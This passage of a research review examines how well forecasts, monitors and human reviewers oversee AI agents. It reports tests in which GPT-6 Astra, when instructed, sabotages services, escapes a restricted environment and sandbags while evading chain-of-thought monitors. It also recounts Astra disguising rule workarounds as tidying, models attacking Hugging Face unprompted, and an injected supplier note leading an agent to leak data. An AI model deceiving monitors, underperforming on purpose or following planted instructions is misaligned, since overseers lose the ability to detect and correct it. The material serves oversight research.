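*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three conditions to try to identify which part of such a safeguard accounts for its effect. With no prediction, the agent acts on its own judgement. With optional forecasts, the agent can request a world model's forecast of what a proposed action would lead to, and may ignore it. With compulsory checks, the safeguard obtains a forecast for each action it covers, blocks the action if the risk is too high, and checks every replacement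 the agent proposes. The world model follows SafePred's method, and by default the same language model serves as both agent and world model.

In HarnessAudit, the agents did digital office work, such as filing a compliance report, with limits on which tools, files and information they could use. In IS-Bench, they did simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. The office scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and give credit for partial success. The household figures are percentages of runs.

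| Agent | Forecasts | Office safety | Office completion | Household task completed | Completed and confirmed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 76.8 | 83.6 | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| | Optional | 73.4 | 84.4 | 77.6 | 24.2 |
| | Compulsory | 85.1 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | None | 69.5 | 88.1 | 96.2 | 20.4 |
| | Optional | 70.1 | 88.2 | 96.8 | 20.0 |
| | Compulsory | 72.2 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 33.0 |
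| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | 64.4 | 85.7 | 98.7 | 28.3 |
| | Optional | 62.5 | 84.2 | 96.6 | 28.9 |
| | Compulsory | 74.5 | 77.3 | 94.2 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | None | 72.5 | 89.8 | 97.5 | 27.5 |
| | Optional | 75.1 | 83.3 | 95.0 | 22.0 |
| | Compulsory | 78.3 | 85.2 | 94.0 | 26.0 |

Compulsory checks raised all four agents' safety scores on office tasks by between 2.7 and 10.1 points, but lowered completion scores by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for Terra. On household tasks, only Gemini's score for completing tasks safely rose, by 12.6 points, while GLM's fell by 7.1.

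Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. In the household tasks, Terra's rate of safe completion was 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available, even though it never requested one. Unless the offer of a forecast changed its behaviour, a gap of that size can arise by chance.

The evidence that optional forecasts harmed Qwen looks stronger. Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen as the agent and replaced its world model with Gemini-3.7-Flash and then with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Office safety fell by 5.9 points with Gemini and 4.8 with DeepSeek when forecasts were optional, compared with 3.4 when Qwen made its own. It rose each time when checks were compulsory.

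The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that a forecast can do harm by confirming an unsafe plan. In one office task, an agent had already drafted a compliance report and decided that asking for a forecast was "defensible and low-cost". The forecast predicted no violation, and the agent filed the report exactly as drafted. The benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. In this and two similar cases, the agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of what it was about to do. Agents did generally react to forecasts, and in office tasks they took a different action from the one they had asked about in 88% to 95% of cases. But the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%.

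Compulsory checks also increase token use. An average office task used about 850,000 tokens with them, 6.3 times the 135,000 used without any forecasts. For household tasks, the ratio was about 3.2.

### Risks the forecasts missed

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately from the agents' decisions. They gave seven models the beginning of a recorded run and the next proposed action, and asked them to predict whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The furthest action the models had to assess was the sixth in office tasks and the third in household tasks.

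A model can be accurate overall and still have low recall, the share of risky actions it catches, because most actions are harmless. Zhao and colleagues found this in several models, whose recall dropped sharply after the first action while their accuracy stayed fairly steady. The models also became worse at naming the rule at stake. But recall held up comparatively well in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate environments for agents, and some of the household results recovered at the third action.

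These figures probably understate how well a model could assess a plan it was given in full. The world model was given only the next action, so to judge the sixth it also had to predict what the agent would do in between. Some of its misses may therefore come from mispredicting the agent's actions rather than their consequences.

A safeguard could have higher recall with the task's own rules than with rules from other tasks or general safety advice. One with no rule about audit logs might therefore miss their deletion even if the world model can predict it.

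### Decision faithfulness

A decision is faithful to a forecast if it depends on what the forecast means. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with a decision that depends only on the presence of a forecast or on the machinery around it. Changing the content of the forecast and checking whether the behaviour changes can distinguish the two.

When checks are compulsory, each forecast gives a risk judgement and an explanation. The judgement determines whether the safeguard blocks the action, and the explanation is for the agent to read. Zhao and colleagues altered these in several ways. The table shows some of the results for Qwen in the office tasks.

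| Feedback | Explanation the agent reads | Basis for blocking | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Original | Original risk judgement | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant | Unrelated text | Original risk judgement | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted | Reversed | Reversed risk judgement | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox | Result of a trial run | Result of a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

In the irrelevant condition, the agent read sentences such as "This workspace contains several folders and documents." Qwen's safety score rose by 3.46 points and its completion score fell by 10.49. The forecast's original risk judgement still determined which actions the safeguard blocked, but Qwen did not need a meaningful explanation to get the safety benefit. A meaningful explanation seems to have helped it find an acceptable way to finish the task. GLM showed the same pattern. Gemini's safety and completion scores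 both fell when it read irrelevant text, so the content of the explanation did contribute to its safety.

Inverting the forecast makes the safeguard block actions it considers safe and allow those it considers risky. Qwen's safety score was then the highest in the table, and Gemini's reached a perfect 100 while its completion score fell to 4.7. The safety scores were probably high because most of the agents' actions were harmless, so the inverted safeguard blocked nearly everything and left the agents few chances to break rules. Someone who compared safeguards by safety score alone would choose the inverted one.

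For the sandbox condition, the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. This removes most of the error from the forecast, but violations remained. Compared with normal forecasts, sandbox results raised Gemini's safety score by about 10 points and left Qwen's and GLM's slightly lower. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fail to carry the implications of a correct forecast into later decisions. The violations could also remain because a trial of a single action cannot reveal harm that builds up over several, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

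In one household case, a forecast of danger stopped an agent only temporarily. The agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The safeguard blocked the action and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch, so it proposed pouring again. This time the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although its output still described the strip as live. The agent poured and failed the safety check. The danger had not changed between the two proposals, so this is a small example of a plan getting through because the safeguard judged it twice.

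Training might tie forecasts more closely to decisions. *JANUS* (2026) trains one model to identify current risks and to predict later unsafe outcomes from an unfinished run. According to Zhao and colleagues, the training rewards a prediction for contributing to the safety judgement. This encourages useful predictions, but a prediction can lead to the right judgement even if it is wrong about the future.

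The disk-space agent is an extreme case because it never reads its printed forecasts. If an engineer replaced "40% free, all services running" with an unrelated sentence, the agent would still choose plan C. Testing the faithfulness of its decisions therefore requires changing the predicted vector.

### Agents with an exact simulator

Agents can also fail to use error-free forecasts. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that can process images an exact copy of their environment, where they could try out an action whenever they liked before taking it for real. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding an object in a room, moving things with a robot arm, and playing Sokoban.

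With the simulator available, the average success rate fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose for two. GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake but only from 47% to 48% overall. Llama-4-Maverick ran a simulation in 99.6% of its tasks, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ran one in only 6.6% of its tasks. When Qian and colleagues instructed the agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell further in every task.

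The most common problems were getting stuck in loops and planning repeatedly without making progress. Tasks with more simulations had lower success rates, though this may be partly because agents simulate more when a task is hard. Qian and colleagues also tested the models on questions about images, with a video generator supplying the forecasts. The agents often used the generator to confirm a single guess. If the guess was wrong, the generator could produce a plausible scene that seemed to support it. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several hypotheses and choosing the one that fits best.

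WebDreamer works in much this way, and forecasts did improve its performance, perhaps because its program decides when to simulate and picks the action with the best score. The language model therefore cannot skip the forecasts or lose track of them. Qian and colleagues also tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle a simulator better. The optional forecasts in Zhao and colleagues' study, which used later models, suggest that the problem had not disappeared by November 2026.

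### Recording what an agent expects while it learns

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield can guarantee that an agent's expectations match its values because they record the expectations during training. Their method applies to agents that learn a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*, which estimates the total reward that will follow. In the common method called Q-learning, the agent takes an action, receives reward *r*, arrives in state *s*′ and makes the update

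*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*\*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where *a*\* is the action with the highest value in *s*′, α sets the size of the update and γ discounts the future. These values summarize how good the future will be but leave out what will happen in it.

Yau and colleagues therefore have the agent keep a second record, the belief map *H*(*s*, *a*). It is a list of how often the agent expects to pass through every possible state and action later on, with distant visits counting for less. The agent updates it at the same moments and by the same rule:

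*H*(*s*, *a*) ← *H*(*s*, *a*) + α [**1**(*s*, *a*) + γ *H*(*s*′, *a*\*) − *H*(*s*, *a*)].

Here **1**(*s*, *a*), which takes the place of the reward, is a list with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. If *Q* and *H* both start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly *Q*(*s*, *a*) throughout training. The map therefore breaks down the number the agent uses to rank its actions.

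They also argue that nobody can, in general, recover this information from the values after training. Their example is an agent with two routes to a total reward of 2. Setting out on either route has a value of 2, so nobody can tell from the value which later states the agent expected. A belief map could separate a clean-up that keeps the audit logs from one that has the same value but deletes them, provided that the agent's list of states distinguishes the two results.

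Simulating the trained agent shows what would happen, not what the agent learned to expect, so it cannot fully substitute for examining those expectations. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of experience. Its belief map showed that it overestimated its chance of going over 21 if it took another card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early.

The argument concerns only values and does not rule out finding an agent's expectations in a network's activations, where probes have found planned moves in Sokoban. The guarantee holds only for agents that store their values in a table. A deep network starts from random numbers, so its belief map may not match its values, and a map with an entry for every state and action becomes impractical in a large world. Yau and colleagues call the recorded outcomes intended, but the map also contains side effects the agent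 merely expects. Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, foreseeing an outcome is not enough to intend it.

### Explaining an agent to people

Yau and colleagues did not test whether people understand belief maps. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* included a pilot survey in which 82 participants compared pairs of explanations for an agent crossing a grid with traps and a monster. They tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave a lot of information. Participants said which explanation helped most, but the survey did not test their understanding.

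Later studies measured understanding, with mixed results. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared complete descriptions of an agent's expected behaviour with descriptions of how it differs from a familiar agent. The complete descriptions were generally more effective when they were the same length or shorter, and no less effective when they were longer. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), people saw examples of an agent's behaviour in a wider variety of situations than usual, which helped them in one of two tasks.

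*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effect. The researchers showed 70 people, recruited online, videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional world. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not work out the answer from common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants had to pick the object and what had happened to it from lists that allowed 16 combinations.

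All participants saw the video and four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the world should have looked like for the agent to take the right action. The agent was a version of DreamerV3. To make the pictures, Singh and colleagues trained a second world model on the agent's experience in reverse order, so it predicts the state before an action from the state after it. Given the action the user wanted and its result, this model generates a situation in which the agent would likely have taken that action.

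Participants who saw the pictures identified the cause in 64.9% of cases, compared with 26.5% for those who did not. They took about as long and reported less mental effort. In the hardest scenario, where the missing object was not essential to the recipe, the rates were 27% and 3%.

This is good evidence that people without expertise can use pictures decoded from a latent world model. But the pictures show the conditions under which the agent would have acted differently, not the consequences it predicts. The researchers deliberately trained agents that would fail when anything moved, which probably made the cause easier to see. Participants who saw the pictures also trusted the agent more, but the study included no misleading pictures, so it can't show whether those would have reduced that trust.

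### People who approve or reject an action

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied actions that look harmless alone but complete something the user has forbidden. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, so an overseer judging the action before it happens can detect the problem only from the file's history.

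Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. The most developed screen showed the consequence of the pending action. For example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor, but not that this would break the user's instruction.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
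|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the consequence as well seems to have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, reviewers' harmful approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower than with the added facts alone, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For harmful requests that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 with each of the last two screens, and one sentence may be too short to convey such a chain.

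Reviewers who were shown a correct statement of the consequence still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests and rejected about 14% of the harmless ones. If only one request in 100 were harmful and these rates stayed the same, about 19 of every 20 rejections would be mistakes. In practice the rates would probably change, because people who rarely see a harmful request get used to approving.

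The statements in this study were always correct, and they came from a record of the agent's actions and of which files went into which, not from the agent's own account. In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it was used as an automatic block, the number of malicious runs in which one agent did something unauthorized fell from 52 of 120 to six, while completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100. As in Zhao and colleagues' office tasks, blocking prevented harm without anyone having to read and understand the explanation.

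In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged whether agents had completed their tasks correctly. Hossain and colleagues report that the study's new display helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

### From separate forecasts to an agent's own rollouts

Some of the failures in these trials cannot occur in an agent that plans by scoring its own latent rollouts. Such an agent cannot skip the simulation, as GPT-5.6-Terra did in the household, or run it and then fail to use the result, because its choice depends on its predictions by design. However, that choice may not depend on the part of a prediction that matters to the overseer, such as the loss of the audit logs, and the decoder may leave that part out or get it wrong.

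The gains from compulsory checks should partly carry over to latent planners, because a safeguard that blocks plans based on a decoded forecast works whether or not the agent reads the forecast. But these trials tested safeguards against agents that did little search. Chen and colleagues' agent proposed one action at a time, and Zhao and colleagues' agents also submitted single actions, which they revised after a rejection. Miss rates would probably be higher for a latent planner that compares a thousand plans before submitting one, because of the optimizer's curse.

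If developers replaced SafePred's world model with a decoder that reads the agent's own vectors, they would not need to compute a second forecast and might learn more about what the agent expects. But they would lose the protection of an independent model. Zhao and colleagues gave up some of that independence by using the same language model as both the agent and the world model, although it still made each forecast afresh rather than reporting the prediction behind the agent's choice.

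People in these trials were never asked to approve a plan based on a decoded latent forecast. Singh and colleagues came closest by showing participants decoded pictures, but the participants were explaining failures that had already happened. Hossain and colleagues call for a study in which some of the stated consequences are deliberately wrong or incomplete, to measure how often reviewers notice. For a latent planner, such a study could use a real decoder's mistakes, which may be harder to spot than errors that people invent.

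## Observations from deployed systems

Deployed agents handle far more tasks than agents in any trial, but developers do not randomly assign agents to reason in text or in latent space. A change in what monitors can see usually comes with a larger model, new training data and new safeguards. The best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. Astra still writes a chain of thought, so it is not a latent planner with a decoder, but it can do much more than earlier OpenAI models before it writes anything.

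### The report about recurrent depth

Two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique which improved Astra's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. The report relied on an anonymous source, and OpenAI did not deny it. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, identifies the technique as recurrent depth, the looping of layers that Geiping and colleagues used.

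Safety researchers were alarmed. According to Hashim, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that, if the report was accurate, this might be the worst setback yet for AI safety. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, quotes Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, who thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If one leading company loops its layers a little, others may follow and loop them more, until nobody can read the reasoning.

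Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to an incident in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened. This is good evidence that investigators found the text useful, but it does not show how much they would have learned without it. OpenAI could estimate that by giving a second team only the record of actions and comparing the two accounts.

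Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons that do not depend on architecture. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report on monitorability.

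A factor of two is small compared with what latent reasoning allows. Geiping and colleagues' loops multiplied the number of layers by more than 16. Looping also doesn't have to make a model unusually deep. A model with 60 layers that runs 20 of them three times performs 40 + 3 × 20 = 100 layers of computation, the same as an ordinary 100-layer model, but needs less memory for its weights. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra has to write down its longer chains of reasoning, as other models do.

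Outsiders cannot check the figure because OpenAI kept GPT-4's architecture secret. Even if the figure is right, two models of equal depth can differ greatly in how much reasoning they do without writing it out.

### What the monitors detected

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares monitors that read only Astra's reasoning, only its actions, or both. OpenAI used the tests from Guan and colleagues for ordinary conditions, where nobody encouraged Astra to evade the monitors. Again, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions. But Astra was harder to monitor from its reasoning than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and generally also harder to monitor from reasoning and actions together.

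Most of the decline came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which are also more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, much of the gap closed. Astra remained harder to monitor even at greater lengths in two tests, one of destructive actions and one of health questions that include a patient's opinion. The added information changed Astra's answers in these tests, but its reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of that information. In a test with impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rule.

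Action-only monitors did better on Astra than on Sol, but OpenAI read individual runs and found that greater openness explained only part of the gain. In two tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence on them more often. In a third, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored as more monitorable because it hid them less skilfully. In two others, the difference came mainly from the monitor misjudging Sol. A higher monitorability score can therefore mean that a model is more open or only that it is worse at hiding things, and a more capable successor might lose the second kind of gain.

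OpenAI also tested Astra under adversarial conditions, instructing it to misbehave and, in most cases, to avoid detection. The monitors could not see these instructions. Recall in the table is the share of misbehaviour that a monitor caught.

| What Astra was told to do | Monitor of reasoning only | Monitor of reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a planted system | 100% recall | 100% recall |
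| The same, knowing that a monitor reads its reasoning | Substantially lower recall | 100% recall |
| Sabotage copies of OpenAI's own services | Evaded much more often than by Sol | Evaded almost never |
| Break out of a restricted environment | Evaded, especially when Astra reasoned little | Never evaded |
| Answer questions wrongly on purpose, undetected | Under 11% recall | Close to zero recall |
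| Fail coding tasks on purpose, undetected | Zero recall | 2.1% recall |

The first four rows involve conspicuous actions, and seeing those actions compensated for what the reasoning no longer revealed. The last two involve sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, where the harmful act looks like an ordinary wrong answer or failed task. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag in secret.

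The right-hand column includes different kinds of monitors. In the sabotage test, OpenAI's specialized monitor was allowed to raise many false alarms, because the aim was to find out whether any reasonable monitor could detect the problem. The production system, which monitors real traffic, can page the security team for only some alarms. Astra sometimes kept its sabotage from receiving the highest priority, which triggers a page. An overseer should give this result more weight than the near-perfect one, since no company can page its staff for every suspicious line of code.

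For sandbagging, the right-hand column gives the recall of the production system's first layer, a general monitor. On the multiple-choice questions, this monitor caught almost nothing from Astra or Sol. Sol had written down what it was doing, and both the general monitor and a monitor looking specifically for sandbagging could read that reasoning. The specialized monitor caught nearly all of Sol's cases. The general monitor's failure on these questions therefore predates Astra. With Astra, the specialized monitor also fails when the model tries to evade it.

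A related measure is controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its chain of thought, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. Low controllability helps oversight because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it. Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time for chains of about a thousand tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When asked a history question and told to think about something else, Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk in its chain of thought and then answered correctly.

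Recalling a fact takes little reasoning, though. OpenAI also told Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems during a coding job, using problems that normally take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor instructed to look for irrelevant mathematics detected it every time. This supports Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning still has to pass through the text. It is weaker evidence that a monitor would detect harmful plans, because parts of such a plan can look like legitimate work and an overseer will rarely know so exactly what to look for.

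### Thirty minutes of mathematics without writing

The UK AI Security Institute measured how much Astra can do in a single pass through the network, with no written reasoning. The system card reports the result as a time horizon, which is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. For competition mathematics, the institute estimated a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure, meaning that Astra may have seen some of the problems or their solutions in training.

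An independent estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, reached a similar figure with 31 short-answer benchmarks, most of them outside mathematics. It fits a curve that amounts to

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ),

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a problem that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* describes how quickly success falls as problems get longer. Astra got at least 98% on ten benchmarks, so the fitted curve is almost flat, with *k* = 0.28, and it does not drop to one half until *h* = 2.5 hours. Few of the problems are anywhere near that long. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems of two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This brought *h* down to 19 minutes. Their overall judgement is that the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and could be as short as eight minutes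 or as long as an hour.

The imaginary benchmarks are odd, and a reader of the estimate objected that nothing in the data justifies the assumption. But the alternative is to accept an estimate of several hours, which comes from extending a nearly flat line. The gain itself is much less doubtful than its size. Without written reasoning, Astra scored 92% on one set of visual puzzles, up from GPT-5.5's 28%, and 100% on a test of causal reasoning, up from 44%. Contamination could explain some of these jumps, but probably not all of them.

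Although Astra's horizon is half an hour, the same curves estimate that it solves problems 80% of the time only when they are 60 to 90 seconds long, so the horizon does not show that it can reliably do half an hour of silent planning. Its scores also vary widely by type of problem, from 100% on looking up a chain of ten linked facts to 15% on an arithmetic puzzle called KenKen. Neither estimate is based on tests of plans with side effects. A person would take a minute or two to choose between three clean-up plans for the agent that has to free disk space, so a model like Astra might well make that choice without writing anything.

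The AI Security Institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors. It has since reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that its pre-release tests of models show that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Architecture or general capability

Astra differs from Sol in more than its loops. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games. Sol scored 7.8%, according to *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026). A model that much better at reasoning would probably do more of it without writing it out, whatever its architecture.

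Raschka argues that greater capability is the more likely explanation, because stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write out less reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol's smaller sibling, uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, but nobody concludes from this that Sol is less interpretable. The argument accounts well for shorter chains of thought, but less well for the two tests in which Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at the same length.

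Astra's controllability, meaning its control over what it writes, rose markedly during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. In its system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the rise, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. It was still looking for the cause. The statement about architecture does not address the worry about recurrent depth, which concerns what Astra can do without writing.

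OpenAI published a broader study on November 10. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, treat the two abilities separately. They found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. Reasoning without a chain of thought improves when the base model has lower perplexity, and also with some architectural changes. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

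perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives them a half has a perplexity of 2. Lowering this number is the main aim of the first stage of training. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

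The link with perplexity supports Pachocki's statement in September that monitoring would get harder regardless of architecture. But the study also lists architecture among the causes of better unwritten reasoning, as the alarmed researchers had said. In the blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are linked across models, and also holds that architectural changes such as looping can add to the effect.

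Loops may not be the only cause of such a large jump. The researchers who made the independent estimate had earlier predicted, from models released up to April 2026, that time horizons without written reasoning could pass seven minutes by 2028. Astra probably passed that mark in 2026. But better training data can break a trend as easily as loops can, so the surprise shows only that the old trend left something out.

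Comparing Astra with Sol cannot isolate the effect of the loops, because there is no version of Astra without them. OpenAI or another developer could train two smaller models on the same data, one looped and one ordinary, and compare what they can do without writing out their reasoning. The result would depend on what the developer holds equal. If both models use the same amount of computation, the looped one may reason better silently because it is the better model overall. If they are compared at equal perplexity, any remaining difference comes from the architecture, but the comparison leaves out whatever the loops contributed by lowering perplexity. A developer choosing an architecture needs the comparison at equal computation, while a researcher studying whether loops are especially bad for oversight needs the one at equal perplexity.

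The closest published experiment varied the number of passes in the Ouro models. More passes made the reasoning less informative in some tasks but not in others. Those models are far smaller than Astra, but the experiment changed only one thing at a time. On the present evidence, general capability probably explains much of Astra's decline, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the loops contributed.

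### A gap that appears only across many tasks

Comparing results across many tasks can reveal underperformance that no single result shows. In the multiple-choice sandbagging test in OpenAI's system card, Astra answered 84.8% of questions correctly under normal conditions and 68.9% when told to underperform. The production monitor caught almost none of the deliberate mistakes, but the drop in accuracy is obvious when both figures are available.

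An overseer can learn much less from one wrong answer. Astra got 15.2% of the questions wrong normally and 31.1% when sandbagging, so a wrong answer is about twice as likely if it is sandbagging. After seeing one wrong answer, an overseer who had put the chance of sandbagging at 50% would raise it to about 67%. Astra would probably have given about half of its wrong answers while sandbagging anyway, so an overseer who knew that the gap existed could still be unable to tell which mistakes were deliberate.

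With about 110 independent questions in each condition, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size. For a drop half as large, the same chance of detection would require about 380 questions in each condition.

A readable forecast would not have helped much. If Astra had predicted before the test that it would get about 69% of the questions right, the result would have confirmed the prediction. But like the purchasing agent's forecast, the prediction would have left out a better alternative that Astra did not take.

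OpenAI knew when Astra was sandbagging because it had instructed the model to do so. To find underperformance that nobody asked for, a developer has to guess what might cause it. A developer who suspected that a model held back on safety research could give it the same coding tasks twice, described once as safety research and once as research on making models more capable. Unlike the comparison between Astra and Sol, this test would have a control, because the model and the tasks would stay the same and only the description would change. A lower completion rate when the tasks were described as safety research would be good evidence that the description affected the model's work, but would not show why.

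The method finds only differences that somebody thought to test, and it would show no gap if the model held back equally on both kinds of research. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would sabotage safety research unprompted in a simulated AI company and found no sabotage. It cautioned that its tests covered a narrow range of behaviour and that a model may act differently in a simulation.

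Counting a monitor's alarms is a poorer substitute for counting results. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Leaving false alarms aside, the number of flags is

tasks × rate of misbehaviour × recall of the monitor.

If Sol misbehaved in 1% of 54,000 tasks and the monitor caught 80% of the cases, it would raise 432 flags. Astra would produce half as many, 216, if it misbehaved half as often, or if it misbehaved just as often but the monitor caught only 40% of the cases. Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so it is worth checking whether the monitor is missing more cases. Less misbehaviour is still the more plausible explanation for serious cases, because they tend to be visible in the model's actions, and OpenAI's other tests, which examine what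 Astra does, also found it more likely to respect limits. For sandbagging, a fall in flags would be almost no evidence of a fall in misbehaviour. OpenAI could distinguish the two explanations by planting the same known violations in both models' records and measuring how many the monitor finds.

### Robots that generate a video before they move

Astra's difficulties come from reasoning that no longer appears in the text. Some robots have nearly the opposite problem, in that people can see the intended result but not how it was chosen. An example is the world model that 1X, a maker of humanoid robots, introduced in 2026. The robot receives an instruction and a camera image. A video generator produces a short clip of the robot carrying out the instruction, and a second network works out which movements would produce that clip. The robot then makes those movements.

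For an overseer, a video that determines the robot's movements is better than a line of text decoded beside a plan. The disk-space agent would choose the same plan whatever its display printed, whereas changing the video changes what the robot does. The robot's plan has to pass through a video that people can watch, much as a long chain of reasoning has to pass through written tokens. This protection would weaken if developers trained the two networks together purely for success, because the video generator might then learn to pass on information in image details that people do not notice.

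The video is closer to an intention than to a forecast. The generator receives the instruction as input, so it may show a cup arriving safely on the shelf because someone asked for that, even if the cup is too slippery to hold. Hafner and colleagues avoided this problem in Dreamer 4 by keeping the task out of the part that predicts frames. A video planner cannot easily do the same, because the instruction determines which future it generates.

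The rate at which a robot's actions match its predicted videos can be high even when the videos predict none of its failures. Suppose a robot attempts 100 tasks, the video shows success every time, and the robot succeeds in 80. The agreement rate is 80%, but the videos did not help anyone predict any of the 20 failures. A constant message saying "this will work" would have scored the same. A developer who publishes an agreement rate should therefore also publish how many of the failed attempts the video had shown failing.

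Task success is also too coarse a standard for oversight. A robot may put the cup on the shelf, as in the video, but also push a glass off the other end. To catch this, people would compare each recording with its video and list every object that ended up in a different place. They should also compare the recording with a video generated for a different attempt at the same task. If both videos match the recording equally well, the robot's own video shows how the task usually looks, not what this robot is about to do. The test should include cluttered rooms and unfamiliar objects, where an overseer needs the video most. Even a video that matched the recording perfectly would not show what happens outside the frame, or why the generator produced this way of doing the task rather than a safer one.

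### Proposals for reporting

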